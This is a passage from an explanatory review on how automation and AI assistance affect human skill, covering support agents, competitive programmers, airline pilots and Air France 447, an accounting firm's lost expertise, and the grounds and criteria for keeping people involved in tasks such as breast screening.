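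With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled agents had no significant gain in overall productivity, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's recommendations distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate answer instead of writing a better one.

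Outages of the AI assistant showed how well agents could work without it. They lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and often affected only some of the agents at a company. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system by running a test. Such a breakdown is a useful way to measure fallback skill because nobody can prepare for it.

During outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished chats 15 to 25% faster than they had before getting it. The gain was small if an outage came after one month with the assistant, but noticeable if it came after three. If agents had merely come to depend on the suggestions, they should have slowed down without them.

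Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions at first showed no improvement during outages, even after months with the assistant, while those who had followed them closely improved quickly. This difference suggests that agents learned from the suggestions rather than from ordinary experience on the job, which could also make people faster. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to improve.

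The estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The speed-up was, if anything, larger during outages than when the assistant was working (10 to 15%), which is hard to explain by learning alone. Agents may have received easier questions during those hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also knew only how long each chat lasted, not whether it solved the customer's problem. Good agents often spend longer asking questions at the start to avoid solving the wrong problem, so shorter chats may mean worse service.

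The published outage results do not separate the best agents from the rest, so the assistant may have taught beginners while weakening the skills of the best agents, whose conversations had trained it. All the agents still got plenty of practice, because they adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average and received none in 30 to 40% of chats. A newer system that drafts every reply might leave them with much less practice.

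### Competitive programmers

An outage tests people after weeks or months with AI, while Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed programmers for up to eight years and linked their practice to later contests that ban AI. The sample was 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practice solving programming problems and enter contests that give them a rating, all without in-person supervision. About a quarter had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individual school students. Both competitions normally hold their finals in person, under supervision and without AI.

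Codeforces does not record whether people use AI, so Yao inferred it from how they practised. Someone working without AI typically submits a program, sees it fail, finds the bug and tries again. Someone who submits AI-written code succeeds at the first attempt more often, but if it fails, can't quickly repair code they didn't write. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into one score: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure.

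Before AI coding tools existed, better programmers tended, if anything, to score slightly lower, so the score does not simply measure skill. But it is a weak measure of AI use. A programmer who tests code carefully before submitting it would leave much the same record as one who copies it from a chatbot. Practice shifted in the expected direction among people who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021, but the timing does not match the release of Copilot or ChatGPT. People who had joined in the two and a half years before Copilot solved just as many problems at the first attempt once Yao compared them at the same stage of their careers. The shift was also larger on hard problems than on the easy ones that AI could solve most reliably.

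Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, those with more AI-like practice after ChatGPT's release improved less. A score for AI-like practice one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300 across all users. Among the finalists, Yao found no significant link between the score and rating gains. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it depends on which users are included. When Yao added less active users, finalists with more AI-like practice also improved less.

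These ratings come from unsupervised contests in which people could have used AI, so the ICPC finals are a better test of unaided performance. Among finalists who started competing after Copilot appeared, those whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A one-standard-deviation shift toward AI-like practice was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift among people who started before 2019. A typical team solved about five problems. Only 67 people in the analysis had started after Copilot, and each score was shared by three teammates. The association weakened and was no longer statistically significant when Yao included less active users.

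Yao proposes that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better. Both groups remain on Codeforces, where AI-like practice is associated with slower improvement on average, but the ICPC's qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, would eliminate most of the people who let AI do the work. This explanation fits the results, but Yao inferred it without directly measuring how anyone used AI. Finalists also have coaches, teammates and well-chosen problems, which might protect them from bad habits. The finals exclude people who practised with AI and failed to qualify, so the favourable result there doesn't show how AI-like practice would affect an ordinary beginner.

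Yao uses "erosion" for skill that never forms, so the slower improvement would be missed learning or never-skilling, not deskilling.

### Why AI might teach in one job and weaken skill in another

No single study has compared these occupations, but one possible explanation for the results is that people can learn more from some kinds of machine help than from others. A support agent who sees a good diagnostic question can remember it and ask the next customer. A box around a polyp shows an experienced doctor where that polyp is, but doesn't help with the next patient. The box may help a trainee more, because trainees are still learning what polyps look like, and that would fit Orzeszko and colleagues' results.

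The two jobs also require different kinds of attention. A doctor looking for adenomas must search continuously through mostly healthy tissue, and has a reason to relax when a machine is searching too. A support agent already has a customer waiting with a problem, and still has to read what the customer wrote when using the assistant.

Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves. A coding assistant can give programmers similar practice if it criticises their attempts, but it can also write the program for them. Its effect may therefore vary between people using the same tool. Yao notes a sign of this in Autor and colleagues' experiment with patent lawyers, where juniors who had used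 the AI were more likely than the control group to do either well or badly in later unaided work.

The effect of AI assistance also depends on how skilled its users already are. The least skilled support agents could learn methods from the best, whereas doctors with 28 years' experience had less to learn from a polyp detector and more skill to lose. The support company's best agents, the closest counterpart to those doctors, did slightly lower-quality work while the assistant was on.

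Some of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues timed chats, and Budzyń and colleagues counted patients with adenomas. Rushing makes a support agent look more skilled on the first measure but makes a doctor look less skilled on the second. To compare the two jobs fairly, researchers would need to measure both the speed and the quality of unaided work in each.

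## Pilots and accountants under long-standing automation

Most AI tools for doctors and programmers are only a few years old, so we can't yet observe their effects over an expert's career. Airline pilots have spent their careers working with autopilots and flight computers, and accountants at one firm relied on the same software for seven years. This older automation differs from a chatbot, but it took over whole tasks from trained professionals who were still responsible for the results.

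### Testing pilots without their automation

An airliner has several kinds of automation. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director shows the pilot how to steer, so someone flying by hand only has to follow its cues. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. An alerting system monitors the instruments for faults.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what pilots could still do without these systems. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (where the crew abandons the landing and climbs away). The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers, following instructions but never pointing out a mistake.

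The pilots' hand-flying skills remained fairly good. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. When they flew arrivals this way, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot, they missed 8% of speeds and 2% of altitudes by those margins, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with missed approaches. According to the results table, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, although the article's text reverses the two conditions.

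The pilots had retained their navigation skills much less well. They had to find their way with radio beacons and charts, which they had all trained to do but no longer practised. They could operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were on the route and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where a missed approach begins, six did not fly the published heading after it, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded.

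The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts for them. One fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, which can lead a pilot into a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
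|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeeds false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but had more difficulty checking it and deciding what to do. When the airspeed readings were false, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off at least four warnings before resolving the problem.

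Casner and colleagues conclude that well-learned hand-eye skills last, while the thinking that goes with manual flight needs regular practice. However, they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they inferred the loss from what the pilots remembered of their training. A 1971 experiment they describe gives firmer support. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and ability to do mental calculations deteriorated. The experiment tested the effect of not flying, though, rather than of watching a computer fly for years, and a pilot who watches attentively may still be practising.

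Casner and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about unrelated things 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Inattention may have let their skills fade, or pilots who were less interested in navigation may have been worse at it all along. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

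Two other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) linked pilots' manual handling to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, followed the ideal path less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

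The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the path, but Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot exceeded a fairly generous limit. A pilot whose average deviation has doubled may still be within that limit. Casner and colleagues interpreted Ebbatson's results as "rustiness" that caused few errors of practical importance. In their own study, they found no link between recent practice and hand-flying during arrivals and approaches, but a sample of 16 pilots who all flew the same type of aircraft was unlikely to reveal one. Comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots also has a weakness, because the two groups usually fly different aircraft and may differ in age and career.

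Margondai and colleagues call aviation the "best-established template" for deskilling, citing Casner's finding that motor skills last while diagnosis and decision-making suffer. The 1971 experiment makes that pattern plausible, but the direct evidence they cite linking it to modern cockpit automation comes from those 16 pilots, who were tested only once.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

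The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became false, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. The aircraft also switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took over. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected with large sideways movements of the control stick while pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague said they had "lost the speeds" and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

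A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot flying set full thrust and continued to pull the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the first failure, the aircraft was dropping at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its engines near full power. None of the three identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

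The warning system made the situation harder to understand. It discarded its sensor readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent deep in the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

The BEA traced the crew's failure to several causes, including training, the displays and surprise. Neither copilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had met stalls in a simulator only at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The displays showed no message that the airspeeds disagreed, and the flight director kept disappearing and coming back, sometimes with cues to raise the nose. The sudden technical failure completely startled the copilots, and their teamwork broke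 down as they tried to understand it. The captain had also left without clearly saying which of them was in charge.

Much of this is never-skilling, because nobody had taught the copilots to hand-fly at high altitude. Deskilling is more plausible for stall recovery, which pilots learn in their first few hours of training and then rarely use. The BEA doubted that airline training in general built and maintained the skills needed to recognise a stall. It also cited an internal Air France safety report, which found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots handled aircraft poorly and described "a notable loss of good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings.

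Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) go further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, writing that the aviation field has identified pilots' skill erosion as a key reason for crashes. Applying that claim to Flight 447 would require evidence that its pilots could once have handled the failure, and the BEA had none. Casner's results also count against the idea that long use of automation is enough to explain the copilot's response, since 14 of Casner's 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But those pilots had far more experience, probably expected something to go wrong in a simulator, and had a warning that shook the control column. The warning on Flight 447 was mainly a sound, and another alarm had been sounding for much of the time.

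A lower French court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023 because it found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court held they could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including ice in the probes and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). The conviction strengthens the case that training was inadequate, but it does not show whether the pilots had lost skills or had never acquired them.

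### Similar failures that ended safely

The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and every crew later got it working again. Nine flights had stall warnings. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits of speed and altitude, even though one had an invalid reading for three minutes and twenty seconds. On Flight 447, the initial errors lasted little more than a minute at most on any display.

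The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so failing to use it can't by itself explain the crash of Flight 447. Most of these crews held the aircraft steady or descended a little. A simulation suggests that this would have worked on Flight 447 too. If the copilot had left the stick alone during the first minute, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed altitude.

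These crews flew similarly automated aircraft, and if automation had left pilots generally unable to fly by hand, more of them should have lost control. But holding a stable aircraft steady takes little skill. In 2003, a crew on another A330 behaved more like the crew of Flight 447. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, and one pulled the stick as far as it would go. They set off several stall warnings but pushed the nose down each time, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

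Airline passengers are much safer today than in the 1960s, when cockpits had less automation and pilots had more practice flying by hand. Better engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training all contributed, so the improvement isn't due to automation alone. But any harm from pilots' loss of skill has been smaller than the combined benefit of automation and these other changes.

### An accounting firm that switched off its software

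Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a clearer case of lost skill at a firm they call AccComp, an accounting company in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One unit did the accounts of other businesses, including the records of their fixed assets (long-lasting property such as buildings and machines).

These assets lose value over time, and the accountant must record the loss each year. The work is difficult in AccComp's country because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules. Suppose a business buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. After two years, the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 in the tax records. An accountant must track such gaps for every asset, and a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance,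 so people learn the work mainly by doing it.

AccComp installed software that automated most of the work. For seven years the accountants got the figures they needed without having to work out how the software produced them. One accountant told the researchers that with automation, people don't "contemplate the deep origin of things". The accountants probably had little reason to, since the reports were finished and the clients had their accounts.

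Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the loss of skill as a vicious circle. As people relied more on the software, they became complacent and paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own knowledge and to checking the results. Their skills faded, which made them depend on the software even more. The researchers compare this to what the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". For example, a tired person who drinks coffee feels better at once, but has less reason to fix the lack of sleep, and so needs more coffee.

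In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), Rinta-Kahila writes that efficiency gains overshadowed "abstract concerns about expertise" until problems appeared. Managers could see the time saved every month, but they too could have seen the loss of knowledge only by asking somebody to do the work without the software.

AccComp eventually did this by accident when it replaced the software with a less automated program to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants then found that they no longer knew how to do the task. One, who had been at the firm for 15 years, described feeling unsure how to do it, and the team leader acknowledged that their skills had eroded. The firm's clients had major problems as a result, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. The accountants had to relearn the work laboriously by doing it.

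The accountant with 15 years at the firm had very probably done this work before the software arrived, so her case looks like deskilling. Some colleagues who shared the task had been there for two years or less and may never have done it by hand, which would be never-skilling.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews, most of them with the firm's staff, and the researchers did not test anyone's skills. Some of the difficulty may have come from learning an unfamiliar program while the workload grew. The researchers had set out to study automation in general and discovered the problem when accountants brought it up. To avoid leading interviewees, they used the term "skill erosion" only after the interviewee had raised it.

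The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right that the benefits outweighed the harm, though the firm's clients might have disagreed. The firm had seven years of faster work before a difficult period of relearning, and it could recover because no lives depended on the accounts being ready on time.

### From mechanism to frequency

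A detailed case can show how a failure happened. Flight 447's recorders preserved about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of cockpit sound. From these, the BEA established that the copilot's own inputs, rather than turbulence, caused most of the climb, but it could not determine why he made them. It suggests that he may have followed the flight director, feared flying too fast, or remembered a nose-up angle meant for a stall warning just after take-off. Each explanation points to a different gap in his knowledge, and the recorders can't show whether he would have known better five years earlier.

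Interviews can recover that history, as they did at AccComp, but they depend on what people remember. What the accountants said and the work that stalled once the software was gone are together good evidence that experienced professionals can lose an important skill without their managers noticing. One well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible.

Adding Flight 447 to the BEA's 13 incidents gives one crash in 14, but this doesn't establish a 7% risk of crashing after losing airspeed readings. The BEA left out several known incidents because it lacked enough information about them, and crews may never have reported others. Accident reports also leave out the flights on which automation prevented a pilot's mistake.

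Company cases are subject to selection bias in both directions. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues would probably not have written about skill erosion at AccComp if its staff had coped well without the software. But firms are also reluctant to let researchers see such a loss, so other cases may stay hidden. Professional accountants reviewed the researchers' explanation of how skills erode, which makes it more credible but provides little evidence of how many firms are affected.

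Researchers would have to test the unaided performance of randomly chosen pilots or accountants, including those who have never had a problem, to estimate how common deskilling is. Routine inspections are a poor substitute. The BEA reports that French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which made some 350,000 flights, and that crews generally knew what the inspectors expected to see.

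## How much human participation a task warrants

AccComp could have protected its accountants' skill by having them work out depreciation by hand every year. That might not have been worthwhile, since they would have worked more slowly for seven years to avoid one difficult period of relearning. Before deciding how to keep people involved in a task, an employer or regulator needs to know why they should be involved and roughly how much they should do.

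*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze et al., 2026) gives three grounds for human participation. *Complementarity* applies when people contribute something the machine lacks, such as the ability to taste a recipe an AI system proposed. The *normative or developmental* ground applies when taking part is valuable in itself, because someone must answer for the result or someone wants to learn from the work. *Emergence* applies when the goal takes shape only as people work on it, so nobody could have told the machine at the start what to produce.

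Fourati and colleagues expect complementarity to become a weaker reason for human participation as AI improves, and they expect the other two reasons to last. Several of these reasons can apply to a task, or none. Fourati and colleagues would let machines transcribe speech, convert units and format references.

### What people add to a capable system

Researchers can measure complementarity by comparing a person, an AI system and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

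People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were stronger to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was stronger. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more favourable, but few of the experiments covered them.

Fourati and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that complementary strengths can improve joint performance. They can, but the average effect was negative. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved since then, so adding a person presumably now does harm in more decisions.

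In a late 2023 trial, published in 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written cases to diagnose and let half of the doctors consult the AI model GPT-4. Sánchez reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but access to it made little difference to the doctors' scores.

The 92% score makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers wrote its prompts, whereas the doctors had to work out their own. Each case also came as a finished summary, so the score covers only the last part of a doctor's work, after somebody had already questioned the patient, done the examination and decided which findings to write down.

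Newer trials are mixed. In 2025 the same group published a trial with 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. That put them roughly level with the model alone, so the doctors' participation added no measurable benefit. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a model. All these trials used models that are now old, and the gap between doctors and the best systems on written cases has probably widened.

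A little arithmetic shows how a competent person can make a good system worse. Let *a* again be the share of claims on which the insurer's system is right and *c* the share of its errors that the officer catches, but suppose that she also spoils a share *s* of its correct drafts. Her review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*.

If a reviewer catches half of the errors and the system is right 80% of the time, she can spoil up to 12.5% of the correct drafts before her review does more harm than good. The limit falls to about 4.3% if the system is right 92% of the time, and to about 0.5% at 99%. Her review could therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if her judgement stays the same.

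### Breast screening with fewer human readings

The best evidence against keeping people involved in a task by default comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to that standard procedure or to one supported by AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

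*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
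| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers. The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did. Sánchez points out that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

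MASAI compared screening by AI and usually one radiologist with screening by two radiologists and no AI. The trial shows that a programme can replace most second readings with a good AI system and do better than before. It doesn't prove that a second reading is worthless, because a programme that gave every scan to two radiologists and an AI system might find even more cancers.

In the trial, a radiologist still looked at every scan before switching on the AI's marks, which kept the first judgement independent of them. The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman whose scan was in the AI's highest risk group, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of those 655 women. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by more than a third, and most of these women presumably did not have cancer.

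The arrangement also happened to keep the radiologists in practice. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the standard group, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions. The trial therefore can't show how well they would read after years of using AI on every scan, which is the worry the Polish colonoscopy study raised.

Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 7.0 without it, and that screening with AI took a third less reading. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it.

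Some trials have gone further towards full automation. Hernström and colleagues explain that in a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, AI read the scans alone and sent the few suspicious ones to a meeting of two radiologists, who made the final decision. This arrangement found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists reading the scans (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

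Sánchez describes a system that checked for diabetic eye disease without any specialist reading the images. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected the eye disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't. A clinic with plenty of eye doctors might find it unacceptable to miss about one case in eight, but the system is a large improvement for patients who would otherwise have had no examination.

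### Participation valued for its own sake

A radiologist could accept all these figures and still want to read mammograms, because she finds the work meaningful and wants to stay good at it. Fourati and colleagues count such reasons as grounds for participation, and they still apply when the AI improves. But at the rates in MASAI, double reading for 100,000 women would take about 92,000 more readings than the AI procedure, and radiologists could spend that time on patients with symptoms. While her wish to take part is a reason to offer her the work, it is a poor justification for delaying those patients' care.

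The objection is weaker when the people who bear the burden also get the benefit. A student who works through a proof unaided takes longer, but this harms nobody else. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision even though an experienced surgeon might do better, because future patients will need surgeons. Preserving people's ability to take over when automation fails can justify extra human work in the same way, provided that somebody will need that ability.

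Accountability is harder to judge. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must review and authorise an AI system's recommendation because she remains responsible for the treatment. This helps the patient if the doctor knows the case well enough to explain the decision and correct it. If she can't judge the recommendation any better than the patient can, her authorisation mainly establishes whom a court can blame.

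Mathematicians have had to face these questions sooner than people in most other professions. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. A human solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which the community then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that a rapid flow of AI results will overwhelm this process. They also note that they often assign problems mainly to develop students' skills.

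Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but not with its ranking of goals. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who value understanding as a way to solve problems. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, leans towards the second end. AI may leave mathematicians like him with less of what drew them to the subject.

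His own childhood shows how someone can learn from a problem that is already solved. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, not knowing that Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand that topic better years later. The existing proof did not stop him from learning, but if he could have obtained it in seconds, he might not have spent "happy hours" looking for one.

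*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on the mathematics website Proofs and Prompts, goes further. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill once needed to find longitude. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is the aim but blames universities for rewarding papers instead. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but stay poor at understanding them.

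If Doğan is right, AI systems will also write the explanations. People who want to understand would still have to study them, because nobody can gain understanding by delegating it to a machine. That participation will remain necessary for them however much AI advances, but it means learning mathematics rather than producing it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, therefore proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have for new proofs.

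Mathematics is an easy case in one respect, because an AI system can publish a proof without stopping people from studying the problem at their own pace. But if a doctor must first develop her own understanding of a patient's undiagnosed illness, the patient has to wait for an answer the machine could give today. The medallists' argument supports spending time and money on human mathematics, but it would not justify withholding a better diagnosis.

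### Goals that take shape during the work

Fourati and colleagues rest most of their case on emergence. They call the standard by which a person judges a result the *target*. Ordinary optimisation starts with a fixed target and looks for the best way to meet it. In their account, the target can itself change, which they write as

*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ).

Here *G*ₜ₊₁ is the person's target after the next round of work and *H*ₜ is everything that has happened so far, including the drafts she has seen and her reactions to them.

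Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a modern coffee shop. She can change the product by asking for a brighter picture, or change the method by asking for several rough versions first. After seeing those versions, she may realise that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead, and would then reject the modern coffee shop however well the system drew it.

Interaction can change a person's target to different degrees. It may only *reveal* the target, when the person had a stable preference but lacked the words for it. It may *refine* the target, as when a vague wish for a persuasive paper becomes a set of concrete standards. Or it may *constitute* the target, as when a designer who started out aiming for elegance ends up judging everything by accessibility.

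Fourati and colleagues concede that, for revealed targets, a better machine can infer answers to many of the questions it would otherwise ask. For the stronger kinds, they argue that the machine would have to predict a whole sequence of reactions, each depending on the last. A machine that predicted each reaction correctly 95% of the time would get a full sequence of 20 right only about 36% of the time. But the machine only needs to reach an ending that the person is happy with, and several sequences may lead to one.

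They also argue that a correct guess may not be enough. If the system produces the neighbourhood café at once, the person may turn it down because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. The system could perhaps supply a convincing explanation with the picture, but Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation would then form her target, and participation would have been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

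This reply saves the theory but removes most of its practical content. If reading one persuasive page counts as participation, emergence requires very little of people. Emergence would also be hard to distinguish from manipulation, which Fourati and colleagues define as steering someone while undermining her ability to notice, contest or redirect the influence. They also worry about "target collapse", in which people who use the same system drift towards similar goals because it keeps showing them similar options. The emergence ground therefore gives people a claim to see real alternatives and have time to reject them, but it doesn't settle how much of the remaining work they should do.

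Emergence also favours participation by the person whose goal it is, who may not be the professional. A household insurance policy largely fixes the target before a claim arrives, so emergence gives the claims officer little reason to take part. But the customer may find out whether she wants a cash payment or a repair only when she sees what each would involve.

Nobody has yet measured how common emergence is. Fourati and colleagues suggest giving people with similar initial aims different sequences of proposals and checking whether they end up with different standards. They admit that ordinary changes of mind could look much like emergence.

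### Criteria for proportion

An organisation that wants to match participation to the task can draw five criteria from these arguments and results.

*Severity*, the factor people usually consider first, can be misleading. Higher stakes increase the benefit of catching an error and the harm of introducing one by the same factor. If a reviewer introduces more errors than she catches, higher stakes strengthen the case for removing her. Missing a breast cancer is a very serious error, yet the women in MASAI did better with fewer human readings. Severe consequences do justify spending more to find out which arrangement makes the fewest serious mistakes.

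*Reversibility* mainly affects when people should step in. If the insurer wrongly pays $80 for a rug, it loses $80, and people can check a monthly sample to see whether this happens too often. If it wrongly refuses to repair a burst pipe in January, paying in June does not undo the winter the family spent with the damage. A person should review such refusals before the insurer sends them. Irreversible decisions may be few enough to allow this, as they were in Anthropic's sample of AI agents' actions.

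*Uncertainty* matters because a reviewer can contribute most when the system is likely to be wrong and she is likely to know better, as with an unusual plumbing system or a new policy clause. The system's own scores can be trusted to identify such cases only if somebody has checked them against outcomes. Sánchez cites a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an independent test, it scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that used those scores to decide which patients a doctor should see would have chosen poorly.

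*Contestability* is the affected person's ability to notice a mistake and have it corrected. A customer who receives a refusal can appeal, so some errors will come to light without advance review. A woman who is told that her mammogram is clear can't contest a tumour she doesn't know about. People also rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. The organisation therefore has to do more of its own checking when the people affected are less able to notice errors.

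The need for *fallback skill* can justify human work that doesn't improve today's results. Whether it does depends on Bainbridge's question of whether people would have to take over from the automation, and do so in time. This happened on a small scale in MASAI, when software failures left 342 scans without AI analysis and radiologists gave them the standard double reading. They could do this because they still had the skill and there were enough of them. Double reading takes about 1.8 times as many readings as the AI procedure, so a programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not cover a long outage, however skilled its remaining radiologists were.

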